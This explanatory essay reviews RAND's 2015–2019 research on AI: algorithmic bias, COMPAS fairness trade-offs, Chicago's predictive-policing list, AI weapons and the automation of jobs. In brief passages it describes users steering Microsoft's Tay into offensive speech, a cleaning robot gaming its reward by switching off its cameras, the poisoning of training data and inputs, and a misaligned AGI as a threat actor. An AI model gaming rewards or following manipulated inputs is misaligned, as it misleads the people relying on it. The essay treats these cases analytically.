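# RAND's research on AI and algorithms, 2015 to 2019

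## Who at RAND studied AI, and why

The RAND Corporation is an American nonprofit organisation that researches public policy and lists more than 20,000 publications going back to 1946. It became known during the Cold War for its work on nuclear strategy. Between 2015 and 2019, some of its researchers wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They wanted to know how AI might affect fairness, jobs, security and nuclear deterrence.

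Three of these studies are the best known. In *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017), Osoba and Welser examined how algorithms come to treat some groups of people worse than others. They also examined AI's risks to national security and employment in *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* (2017). In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn used workshops with experts to explore whether AI could upset the balance that has so far kept nuclear states from attacking each other.

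In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed some of the first AI programs in work connected with RAND. They described one of these, the General Problem Solver, in a RAND paper revised in 1959. The program separated the search for a solution from the facts of a particular puzzle, so that it could in principle work on many kinds of problem. RAND's researchers in the 2010s mostly assessed AI that other people had built or might build by 2040.

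### A small circle and private money

Clients pay for much of RAND's research, but the bias report and the nuclear paper started in RAND's own Center for Global Risk and Security, which Andrew Parasiliti directed. Osoba and Welser thank Parasiliti for sponsoring their work, and Geist and Lohn thank the centre and its director for initiating theirs. Contributions from the centre's advisory board of business leaders, philanthropists and former policymakers paid for the bias report, supplemented by fees that RAND had earned on client work. Gifts from RAND's supporters and income from its operations paid for the nuclear paper.

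RAND carried out both projects through RAND Ventures, which it uses to spend philanthropic money on questions of its own choosing. The researchers could therefore take up a speculative subject without first finding an agency that wanted an answer, but no agency had committed to using the results.

The nuclear paper also belonged to a larger programme called Security 2040, which explains why its authors looked so far ahead. Michael Rich, then RAND's president, launched the programme, and Parasiliti's centre managed it. RAND's *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, the programme's 2018 brochure, lists three opening projects:

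- Geist and Lohn's study of AI and nuclear stability.
- A study of 3D printing, which might let criminals print weapons and help isolated states get around sanctions.
- A study of speed itself, on whether policymakers can keep up as technology, transport and communication all accelerate.

Other projects on quantum computing, the battlefield of 2040 and young Americans' views of security were under way. Neither of Osoba and Welser's 2017 papers is on the list, although Welser co-wrote the study of speed.

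The researchers came from different fields. Osonde Osoba was an engineer who also gave a TEDx talk in November 2017 on how AI picks up human shortcomings from data. Edward Geist had a doctorate in Russian history and specialized in nuclear security. Andrew Lohn had a doctorate in electrical engineering and had used AI to route drones, identify whale calls and predict the results of basketball games, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, an article on the RAND paper. William Welser IV worked with all three. He wrote both 2017 papers with Osoba, advised Geist and Lohn, and had written about AI weapons with Lohn and Parasiliti in 2016.

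Because of this overlap, agreement among the three papers, for instance that people trust machines too readily, is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. It comes partly from colleagues who read each other's work and advised each other.

RAND issued the bias study as a research report and the other two as Perspectives. A research report documents a piece of research, while RAND says a Perspective is meant "to provide an informed view on a timely topic of interest", so its authors can rely more on judgement. There is some reason to trust the research report more, because Osoba and Welser name two reviewers, John Seely Brown and Timothy Gulden, while Geist and Lohn name none. But that is weak evidence that nobody reviewed the nuclear paper. RAND says that experts inside and outside the organisation peer-review its research, and this can include Perspectives.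 In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a later paper in the series, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) thank one reviewer from RAND and one from another research centre.

Readers also can't tell much from the label about the evidence behind a publication. The bias report is mostly a review of other people's findings, with one simulation added. Geist and Lohn's Perspective is based on three workshops that RAND held for it. The workshops produced new material, but it is expert opinion about the future, which a reviewer can check for consistency but not for truth.

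### What AI could do in 2017

Osoba and Welser distinguished general AI, which would rival or exceed a person's flexible intelligence, from narrow AI, which learns a single kind of task, such as recognising speech or images. The systems in everyday use were narrow. The best of them used deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple connected processing units. Osoba and Welser attributed the success of narrow AI partly to enormous growth in computing power, and they expected learning systems to become more widespread because of the growing supply of data.

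AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, was the most celebrated AI system of the time. According to the World Economic Forum article, it once made a move so strange and effective that its opponent left the room and then needed 15 minutes to reply. News that AlphaGo had beaten the world's best player came on 23 May 2017, two days before AI researchers and nuclear specialists met in San Francisco for the second of Geist and Lohn's workshops. Osoba and Welser cited AlphaGo as a sign of how far the pursuit of general AI had come, which seems generous because it could only play Go.

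Geist and Lohn acknowledged that they used "AI" loosely. They included recent and future advances but left out techniques that had long been in use, even for tasks that once needed a person. Under this definition, AI is always the newest part of computing, so it is hard to say later whether a forecast about "AI" came true.

Osoba and Welser were more careful with their terms, three of which come up throughout RAND's work. An algorithm in the ordinary sense is a finite list of precise instructions, like the steps for working out a tax bill. A learning algorithm is also a set of instructions, but its instructions make it repeatedly adjust its own behaviour in response to data and a measure of how well it is doing. A tax calculator can be checked against the tax code, whereas checking a learning algorithm means confirming that the programmers implemented the learning procedure properly and then,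 separately, that what the system learned is acceptable.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay worked as designed and was still a disaster for the company. Osoba and Welser describe its algorithms as properly implemented, and extensive testing in controlled settings had revealed no problems. But Tay was built to learn from the people who talked to it, and once it was on Twitter, users exploited that feature to steer it into making offensive statements.

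Osoba and Welser use "artificial agent" to mean any device or decision aid that relies on automated, data-driven or algorithmic learning procedures. The term is broad enough to cover both a credit-scoring formula and AlphaGo. Readers in 2026 are likely to take "agent" to mean a language model that carries out long tasks by itself, which Osoba and Welser did not have in mind.

Automation bias is the human tendency to trust a machine's output more than its error rate warrants. Osoba and Welser took the term from earlier work by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, and they thought culture made the tendency worse, because people see algorithms as objective and nearly infallible. One problem is that an algorithm applies the same procedure to every case, and people easily mistake this consistency for fairness, even though the procedure can be wrong in the same way every time. Trusting a bad algorithm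 could do far more damage in the operation of an electrical grid than on a dating site, where the result is a bad date.

The best-known case of someone resisting automation bias is that of Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported, with "high reliability", that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov knew the system had glitches and could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The system had in fact misread sunlight on clouds. The case is frightening partly because Petrov had specific reasons for doubt, and an officer with a more trusted system might have had none. The World Economic Forum article uses the story to introduce Geist and Lohn's paper.

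### Commentaries on AI weapons, 2015 and 2016

Lohn, Parasiliti and Welser took a public position on AI in war before any of the three studies. Their 2016 commentary in Defense One, *Should We Fear an AI Arms Race?*, responded to an open letter from the summer of 2015 in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a ban on applying AI to advanced weapons. The signatories were worried about weapons that act without human intervention. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was planning to rely more heavily on AI and unmanned systems. The three RAND researchers opposed a ban and favoured moderate regulation.

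They began by setting out when a ban or no regulation would be justified. A ban makes sense only if the risks outweigh the benefits under every milder option and the ban would significantly reduce the risks. Leaving the technology unregulated makes sense only if the risks are negligible or every possible rule would reduce the benefits more than the risks. If neither extreme is justified, some moderate set of rules is the answer.

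They then sorted the risks into five groups. They thought loss of control over the machines was so unlikely in the near term that they called the risk negligible. Hacking worried them somewhat more, although they thought it would be difficult to write malware for a machine that had configured its own algorithm. They saw little benefit in removing humans from most targeting decisions. The exceptions were cases where a fast machine could prevent an attack, or could allow more time to see whether a person was reaching for a gun or a phone. They also suggested standards for how certain the machine must be before it acts.

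Lohn, Parasiliti and Welser's discussion of mistakes holds up best. Soldiers usually make mistakes one at a time, but many copies of the same AI can make the same mistake at once. If the system mistakes a certain brand of firework for an explosive device, it could endanger many innocent people on the same holiday. They proposed that regulators require variation in how developers initialise and train such systems, so that the copies don't all fail together. They discussed liability last, and leaned towards holding the commander responsible, perhaps with the manufacturer bearing the financial cost.

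The logic of the test is fine. If the benefits outweigh the risks under moderate rules, the case for a ban fails, whether or not a ban would have worked. But the result then depends on the relative size of the benefits and risks, which the three judged without measuring. They conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it.

Lohn, Parasiliti and Welser quote a warning from the open letter's signatories that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier to go to war, but none of the five groups in their list covers this risk. None covers an arms race either, although their title mentions one. These omissions look larger in hindsight, because two years later Geist and Lohn focused mainly on how states react to each other's AI, including to abilities that a rival only appears to have.

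The commentary's remark about malware has held up worst. In 2018 Geist and Lohn reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. A machine that learns its own algorithm can still be hacked in the usual ways, and learning gives attackers some new ones, as Tay showed within weeks of the commentary.

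Geist (2016) had meanwhile rejected a ban for another reason. In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, he argued that AI research had been tied to defence throughout its history, so the race was already under way and could only be managed. He wanted AI researchers to develop a security culture, monitor new weapons technology and hold informal talks across borders that might prepare the ground for arms control. His argument addresses whether a ban could work at all, a question the Defense One commentary had left open.

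An earlier commentary in *Time*, from October 2015 and probably by the same three authors, dealt with AI in general. Conn (2015), in *From Time*, reposted its opening for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The opening responds to Apple's purchase of a small speech-software company and quotes a Forbes prediction that within five years people would be able to talk to a computer as in Star Trek and have it fully understand them. The prediction was a few years too early.

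### RAND's AI work in 2025 and 2026

AI, once a side interest of one RAND centre, is now a large part of RAND's work. By 2026 RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 772 items, on subjects from classrooms to military applications. RAND has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology under Sella Nevo and a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI under Joel Predd. Vermeer and colleagues define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Geist is still involved, and co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

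Gifts and operating income still pay for much of this research, but the donors are more specialised. For the AGI work, Vermeer and colleagues list ten sources that made or recommended gifts, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. They may still influence which questions its researchers study, since people who expect AGI to be dangerous are presumably more willing to pay for research on it.

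The largest change is that RAND's researchers now take loss of control and superintelligence more seriously. In 2016 Lohn, Parasiliti and Welser called the near-term risk of losing control of AI negligible. In 2025 Vermeer and colleagues included a "misaligned AGI", an AI pursuing aims its makers never intended, among the actors that might turn large numbers of robots against the United States. In 2018 Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having only limited relevance to the future of nuclear warfare, because they thought it would make the world unrecognisable and either save or destroy humanity. In September 2026 RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* featured a paper on what American strategy towards superintelligence should be.

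## Algorithmic bias: a literature review, a simulation and police field studies

In *An Intelligence in Our Image*, Osoba and Welser argued that software can do exactly what its programmers intended and still treat people unfairly. Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users taught to be offensive, was one of their examples. Most of their evidence consists of cases from journalism, legal scholarship and computer science in which an algorithm went wrong. Such cases can establish that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is or whether people making the same decisions would have been fairer. Osoba and Welser accepted that human decisions have similar biases, but thought accountability was less clear when a machine was involved.

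### How a working program learns bias

Osoba and Welser put most weight on a system's "data diet", the data it learns from. If people's prejudices shaped the data, the system will tend to reproduce them. Google's autocomplete picked up defamatory associations from users' past searches, and IBM had to stop its quiz-playing system, Watson, from swearing after it learned from some unsavoury text. Reducing human involvement does not necessarily make a system more objective, because when a system learns by itself from human data, nobody is there to stop it from learning the bias too.

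Data can also mislead when it leaves people out. One city set out to find potholes using data from residents' smartphones, which would have meant fewer repairs in poorer areas, where fewer people had smartphones. A system also makes more mistakes about a group when the data includes few examples of it. For a simple average, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has about ten times the error. A credit model is therefore likely to be least reliable for groups that have rarely borrowed.

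Designers can also reward the wrong thing. Many systems learn by adjusting themselves to maximise a score, and a cleaning robot that scores well for detecting little dirt could switch off its cameras. People do much the same when they work out which easy-to-produce signals raise their credit score.

A common precaution is to delete race or sex from the data. This often fails because a learning system can infer the missing variable from correlated ones, known as proxies. ZIP code, for example, predicts income fairly well. Legislators can ban the explicit use of race in hiring or housing, but it is harder to ban the use of a probabilistic guess about someone's race.

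The result can be disparate impact, in which a procedure that looks neutral systematically disadvantages a group. The term comes from American employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose hiring tests had nothing to do with the job and discriminated by race. Osoba and Welser followed the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in applying the idea to algorithms. It suits algorithms because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. In an interview about the RAND report, Osoba told Education Week that AI researchers had long dismissed questions of bias as not "engineering concerns".

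### The case for audits

Computer scientists had already proposed technical fixes. Michael Feldman and colleagues had devised a test for whether an algorithm breaches American disparate-impact rules, and a way to alter the input data if it does. Such fixes usually make the system somewhat less accurate, because they blur information it was using. Osoba and Welser wanted to add less technical remedies: a public that is more sceptical of algorithms, disclosure when an algorithm has influenced a decision, and more diverse developers. Since any remedy makes an algorithm follow somebody's values, they asked "Which values, and who gets to decide?" and urged regulators to show restraint.

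They thought algorithms probably could not be avoided altogether, because there is too much data to make sense of without them. Publishing the code helps only if people can understand it, and a deep-learning system may be too complex for anyone to understand even with full access. They therefore favoured the algorithm audit, which checks whether a system's outputs are fair without needing to examine its inner workings, much as people usually judge each other by their actions rather than their thoughts.

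One of Osoba and Welser's examples points to a weakness in auditing an algorithm's outputs. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study of death sentences in Georgia that covered about 230 variables. The victim's race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases, though Osoba and Welser don't mention that it was the victim's race that mattered. The Court upheld the sentence because the study did not prove that race had affected McCleskey's own case. An audit of outputs produces the same kind of evidence, which might persuade a regulator to act but may do little for a person who wants to challenge one decision. Osoba and Welser hoped that algorithms able to reason about causes would eventually solve this problem.

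### A simulation of policing

The main new evidence in the bias report is a simulation of predictive policing, the use of statistical forecasts to decide where police patrol or whom they approach. Osoba and Welser imagined two groups with the same crime rate. A parameter called vigilance sets how likely the police are to find and prosecute a crime in each group. One group starts with higher vigilance. At each update, the system raises vigilance for the group with more perceived criminality or more recorded enforcement.

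Over 20 updates, the recorded enforcement rates of the two groups move further apart, although their crime rates remain the same. The records then look like objective grounds for watching the first group even more closely. Osoba and Welser point out that a similar rule might suit an oil company, which wants to drill where it has found oil before. But they thought police enforcement should be proportional to crime in every group.

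They don't give the equation that updates vigilance, and the result depends heavily on it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two districts have the same crime rate and the police send 55% of patrols to district A and 45% to district B. If they find crime in proportion to how much they patrol, recorded crime also splits 55/45. Let $s$ be district A's share of patrols now and $s'$ its share after the next update:

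$$s' = \frac{s^k}{s^k + (1-s)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, the next share is proportional to recorded crime, and the split stays at 55/45. With $k = 2$, it is proportional to the square of recorded crime, and the split moves to 60/40, then 69/31, then 83/17. Osoba and Welser's simulation shows that a reasonable-looking rule can make enforcement diverge, but not that the software in any particular police department does so. Even under the proportional rule, the police never discover that the two districts are equally law-abiding.

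Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They modelled patrols as draws from an urn of red and black balls. The colour of the ball determines which of two areas an officer visits, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the balls initially in the urn. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes to the second area almost every time. A proportional rule can therefore also produce runaway feedback when crime rates differ, exaggerating the real difference.

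Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents weaken this effect but don't remove it. In their model, they could prevent it by changing the data that goes into the software, without changing the software. This result is more hopeful than Osoba and Welser's, and more useful to a police department that has already bought a system.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Osoba and Welser also discussed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American sentencing and parole hearings. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as a higher risk for violent reoffending. White reoffenders were wrongly rated as low risk 63.2% more often than Black reoffenders. Osoba and Welser described this as extreme systematic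 bias.

Osoba and Welser left out the reply from Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Northpointe pointed out that among defendants labelled higher risk, about the same proportion of each race were rearrested. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* discussed this reply in February 2017, a month before the latest dates in Osoba and Welser's reference list. The omission matters because they recommended auditing outputs, and an auditor who checked COMPAS by Northpointe's standard would have passed it.

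Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova proved that, short of perfect prediction, a score can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as high risk. $p$ is the group's reoffending rate, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of $p$, their FPRs must also differ.

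In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people, the score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group with 50% reoffending | Group with 25% reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Everyone flagged | 583 | 292 |
| Flagged wrongly | 233 | 117 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
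| False positive rate | 47% | 16% |

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been equally accurate, this difference would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

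Unequal error rates matter more or less depending on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag leads to a longer sentence, people who would never have reoffended serve extra time because of a mistake, and more of them belong to one group. But Chouldechova noted that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false flag might benefit the person flagged.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way around part of the conflict. Researchers adjusted the COMPAS scores so that each score corresponded to the same reoffending rate in both groups, and the labels "high risk" and "low risk" had equal error rates. But Chouldechova's equation implies that the "high risk" label then can't be equally accurate for both groups. The adjustment moves the inequality to the label's accuracy, which may still be worthwhile if it does less harm there.

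The policing simulation suggests a better response to Northpointe's reply than omitting it. Rearrest records include only people the police catch. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its members will be rearrested for the same behaviour. A score could then predict rearrest equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how often the more closely watched group commits crimes.

### Chicago's list of 426 people

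Other RAND researchers had already studied what happens when a real police force gets a prediction, which a simulation can't settle. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated a pilot that began in Chicago in 2013. The police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. For each person, a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology counted how many of the people they had been arrested with later became homicide victims, then did the same for the people those associates had been arrested with. The model predicted who would be killed, although the police also wanted to prevent shootings by offenders. Police staff then adjusted the list by hand.

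The researchers held 43 interviews across all 22 police districts and observed 48 presentations at management meetings. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the list, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention it. Most districts told officers only to make contact with the people on the list. Saunders and her colleagues wondered whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

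To look for a citywide effect, the researchers fitted a time-series model to monthly homicides from January 2004 to April 2014. It estimated a fall of 3.9 homicides a month after the list was introduced, compared with an average of 38. When they reran the model with false starting dates, they found similar falls as early as October 2012, before the list existed. They concluded that homicides had already been falling and that the list made no further difference.

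The researchers also studied what happened to the people on the list. The police would not choose names at random, so the researchers used a quasi-experiment, comparing the people on the list with a similar group. They built that group from 17,754 people who had been arrested and had links to homicide victims, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. The weighted group was equivalent to 273 people. The people on the list still had higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for the difference statistically.

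Over the next year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, and there was no clear difference in arrests for murder. But they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This is the study's most quoted finding, but it is fragile because it comes from nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one result would look striking by chance.

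The Chicago police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. If so, the list may have led to arrests and helped to solve shootings without preventing any. The researchers thought it unlikely that the list had instead provoked more shootings, but they lacked the date of the shooting for four of the nine people arrested.

The arrests fit one step in Osoba and Welser's simulation, in which police attention leads to more recorded enforcement, but they don't establish the whole loop. The researchers could not tell whether people on the list committed more shootings or were just easier to catch, and they did not test whether the new arrests affected later versions of the list.

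Another, more basic problem with the predictions was that only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. People on it were 233 times as likely to be killed as an average resident without a criminal record, yet more than 99% of them survived the year. When an event is this rare, even a large relative risk is of little practical use to the police. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

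An earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomly assigned three police districts to use predictive maps of property crime and three to use ordinary maps of past crime. RAND's 2014 evaluation, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more with the predictive maps. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, and the districts with predictive maps used them in different ways.

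### From single algorithms to whole institutions

An auditor needs a standard of fairness, and COMPAS had shown that reasonable standards can conflict. RAND's *Algorithmic Equity* (2019) drew on philosophy, law and computer science to develop a framework for evaluating algorithms in different settings. Its researchers applied the framework to car insurance, recruitment and criminal justice. They also audited part of North Carolina's criminal justice system, according to a 2019 notice of the same title on the criminology blog Crimbrary.

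With these cases, RAND went beyond collecting examples of failure. Comparing them is useful because a standard that suits one may make little sense in another. Chouldechova had observed, for instance, that choosing people from each group at equal rates can be a reasonable aim in hiring but is hard to justify when predicting who will reoffend. Car insurance differs from both because the purpose of the calculation is to charge riskier drivers more.

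Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argued in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* that an institution can be unfair even if every algorithm it uses is fair. They proposed mapping the chain of decisions made about a person, such as those in policing, pretrial detention, sentencing and parole, so that an auditor can see where an unfair result began. For example, an arrest record that reflects uneven patrols will affect every later decision that relies on it.

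People can also undo an algorithm's benefits. In one child welfare agency, a new model assessed risk more accurately than the old procedure, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified. An audit of the model alone would have missed this. Osoba and colleagues admitted that research programmes like their own still often used such maps only to choose individual algorithms to audit.

### Audits and predictive policing by 2026

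Governments have since adopted the audit that Osoba and Welser recommended, with mixed results. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares the tool's selection rate for each sex and race with the rate for the group it selects most often. American guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower ratio and keep using the tool.

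Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The calculation can also miss discrimination. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same numbers of applicants, the combined data show no gap despite the large gap in each job. American guidelines apply to each job separately for this reason, but an audit under the city's law can pool data from many jobs and sometimes from several employers.

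The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Navigating risk and fairness in pc insurance with algorithmic auditing* (2026) covers work by O'Neil, who found large differences in car insurance premiums between racial groups. Driving records explained some of the difference, but it often remained after O'Neil accounted for age, vehicle type and gender. Insurers and regulators then have to negotiate whether factors such as location and credit history are acceptable explanations, since they may predict claims and also act as proxies for race.

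RAND has kept working on fairness in algorithms. *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (2023) came with a software tool that lets developers weigh fairness against other aims. The report describes such trade-offs as inherent in enforcing equity, which is consistent with Osoba and Welser's point that technical fixes usually reduce accuracy.

A more fundamental objection is that audits mostly compare groups with each other. *Algorithmic fairness category error*, an essay hosted by Princeton's computer science department, argues that defining fairness by comparing groups has come to dominate the field, in hiring, education and welfare as well as criminal justice. A system for deciding whom to jail before trial could treat every race equally and still deny all defendants what the state owes them. This seems right, and an audit of outputs can't easily detect such a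 failure, because there may be no difference between groups.

Predictive policing has fared worse than audits. Chicago's police stopped using their list in November 2019. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as the maps officers used in Shreveport.

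## Security and jobs: a group exercise and a way to rate occupations

In *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*, published in December 2017, Osoba and Welser moved from unfair decisions about individuals to harms that could affect a whole country. They started with a group exercise about what might go wrong in the future, rather than collecting past failures as they had for the bias report.

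Osoba and Welser brought together RAND colleagues from many disciplines and kept AI specialists from dominating. The participants defined AI, brainstormed ways to use it and imagined futures in four subgroups. The two researchers then read the literature on security and the future of work, two areas that every subgroup had named.

An exercise like this is useful for deciding which questions to ask. People who build AI know what it can do, but a lawyer or an economist may be quicker to see what happens once millions of people use it. If four subgroups raise the same subject, it probably deserves a closer look, but their agreement is weak evidence because all the participants worked for RAND, where researchers could be expected to think of security. The exercise also can't show how likely or how large an effect is, since a participant can describe a disaster in detail without knowing the odds.

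### Surveillance, persuasion and four themes

Osoba and Welser argued that an adversary could mislead a surveillance system by feeding it false data. For example, software might learn what normal traffic near a naval base looks like and alert analysts to anything unusual. Without hacking anything, an adversary could send extra lorries past the base every night for months, until the software treated heavy traffic as normal. Automation bias would make the problem worse, since analysts who trust the system have little reason to check the nights when it raised no alert.

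They also thought that artificial agents could make political influence harder to detect. When a propagandist broadcasts one message to everybody, journalists and opponents hear it too and can answer it. Automated targeting can pick out the people most likely to respond and show them different messages, so that few outsiders see any one of them. This is a good argument that a campaign could escape notice, but it doesn't show that the campaign would change many minds.

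Four themes ran through the paper:

- Relying on artificial agents can make a society less resilient, for instance if people lose the skills they would need when the agents fail.
- Artificial agents could cause rapid and fundamental economic and social disruption.
- It matters geopolitically which countries AI researchers and developers choose to work in.
- Artificial agents multiply human attention, so that one person can watch or contact far more people than before. This can have serious effects that nobody planned.

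Economists had already tried to put a number on the disruption to jobs, and their numbers were far apart.

### 47% or 9% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a model to predict these labels from the abilities each occupation requires, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The probability was lower for occupations that needed perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence, which machines lacked. Frey and Osborne counted occupations above 70% as high risk.

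Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 with a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They estimated that only 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk. Their figure for the United States was also 9%, so the choice of countries doesn't explain the gap. The main difference was that they used a survey of what individual workers did, whereas Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score.

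An invented example with 20 workers shows how much this matters. A job counts as high risk if a machine could do the work that fills more than 70% of the worker's time.

| | Clerks | Sales staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Time a machine could take over | 90% for four clerks, 65% for six | 80% for one person, 50% for nine | |
| Average for the occupation | 75% | 53% | |
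| High risk, counting whole occupations | 10 | 0 | 10 (50%) |
| High risk, counting each worker's tasks | 4 | 1 | 5 (25%) |

Counting by occupation puts all ten clerks at high risk, although six of them spend over a third of their time on work that a machine can't do. It also misses one salesperson who is at high risk. Counting by task gives a smaller total when more workers resemble those six clerks than that salesperson, as Arntz and her colleagues found.

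Neither study forecast unemployment, because both covered only what machines could do. The economist James Bessen, quoted in the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, explained why cash machines did not put American bank tellers out of work. The machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 21 to about 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers overall.

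Frey and Osborne's ratings have since had some success at predicting changes in employment. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared them with changes in employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment rose by an average of 8% in low-risk occupations, but fell by 6% in moderate-risk ones and 3% in high-risk ones. The 3% figure gives every occupation equal weight, and a 131% rise in the number of photographic models made it much smaller. Without them, the average fall in the high-risk group would also be about 6%.

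The ratings therefore separated safe occupations from the rest, but didn't distinguish between moderate and high risk. The period studied also included the pandemic, and the 70 occupations are not a representative sample. Broady and colleagues took them from lists of the occupations where Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was most and least useful.

### Occupational chaos and response time

Osoba and Welser proposed their own way to rate occupations, using two scales. Occupational chaos is how many different tasks a worker must handle and how often the worker switches between them. Response time is how long the worker has to act when something comes up. There are four combinations:

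- **Low chaos and long response times.** Accountants do a fairly narrow range of work and often have days or weeks to finish it. Osoba and Welser judged occupations like this the most exposed to automation.
- **Low chaos and short response times.** Assemblers repeat a few tasks but have to keep up with the production line. A machine that replaces them has little to learn, but must be fast and reliable.
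- **High chaos and long response times.** Someone who runs a small charity might raise money, hire staff and negotiate a lease in the same week. There is time to think, but no single program could do all of it.
- **High chaos and short response times.** Firefighters face a different situation at every call and have seconds to react, which makes them hard to replace.

Low chaos makes automation easier because narrow AI learns one kind of task at a time. A few programs might cover most of an accountant's work, whereas a firefighter's would take many, and a way to choose among them. Long response times also make a job easier to automate, because slow software has time to finish and a person has time to correct its mistakes. If a program gets a tax return wrong overnight, someone can fix it in the morning.

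The framework is easy to apply and doesn't require guessing which inventions are coming. But it only ranks occupations, without estimating how many jobs will be lost or when. It also depends on how AI worked in 2017. Large language models can handle many kinds of tasks and answer a customer within seconds, so having varied or urgent tasks now protects office workers less than it did then.

### Jobs lost and jobs exposed

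Much of the current evidence concerns exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published exposure ratings for 831 occupations. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine three studies of what AI could do with two studies of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau warns that high exposure does not necessarily mean employment will fall. The first three studies are based on AI's abilities in mid-2023 or earlier, so the ratings may understate exposure where AI has improved most.

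Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the highest category. Yet according to TechInformed, the bureau projects that between 2025 and 2035 customer service employment will fall by 5% and web developer employment will grow by nearly 4%.

Customer service has the clearest measured losses. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* cites government data showing that the number of representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The government projects a loss of only 141,800 for the whole decade after 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the projection looks too low unless the decline slows sharply. The data don't show how many of the jobs were lost to AI, since employers can also move call centres abroad.

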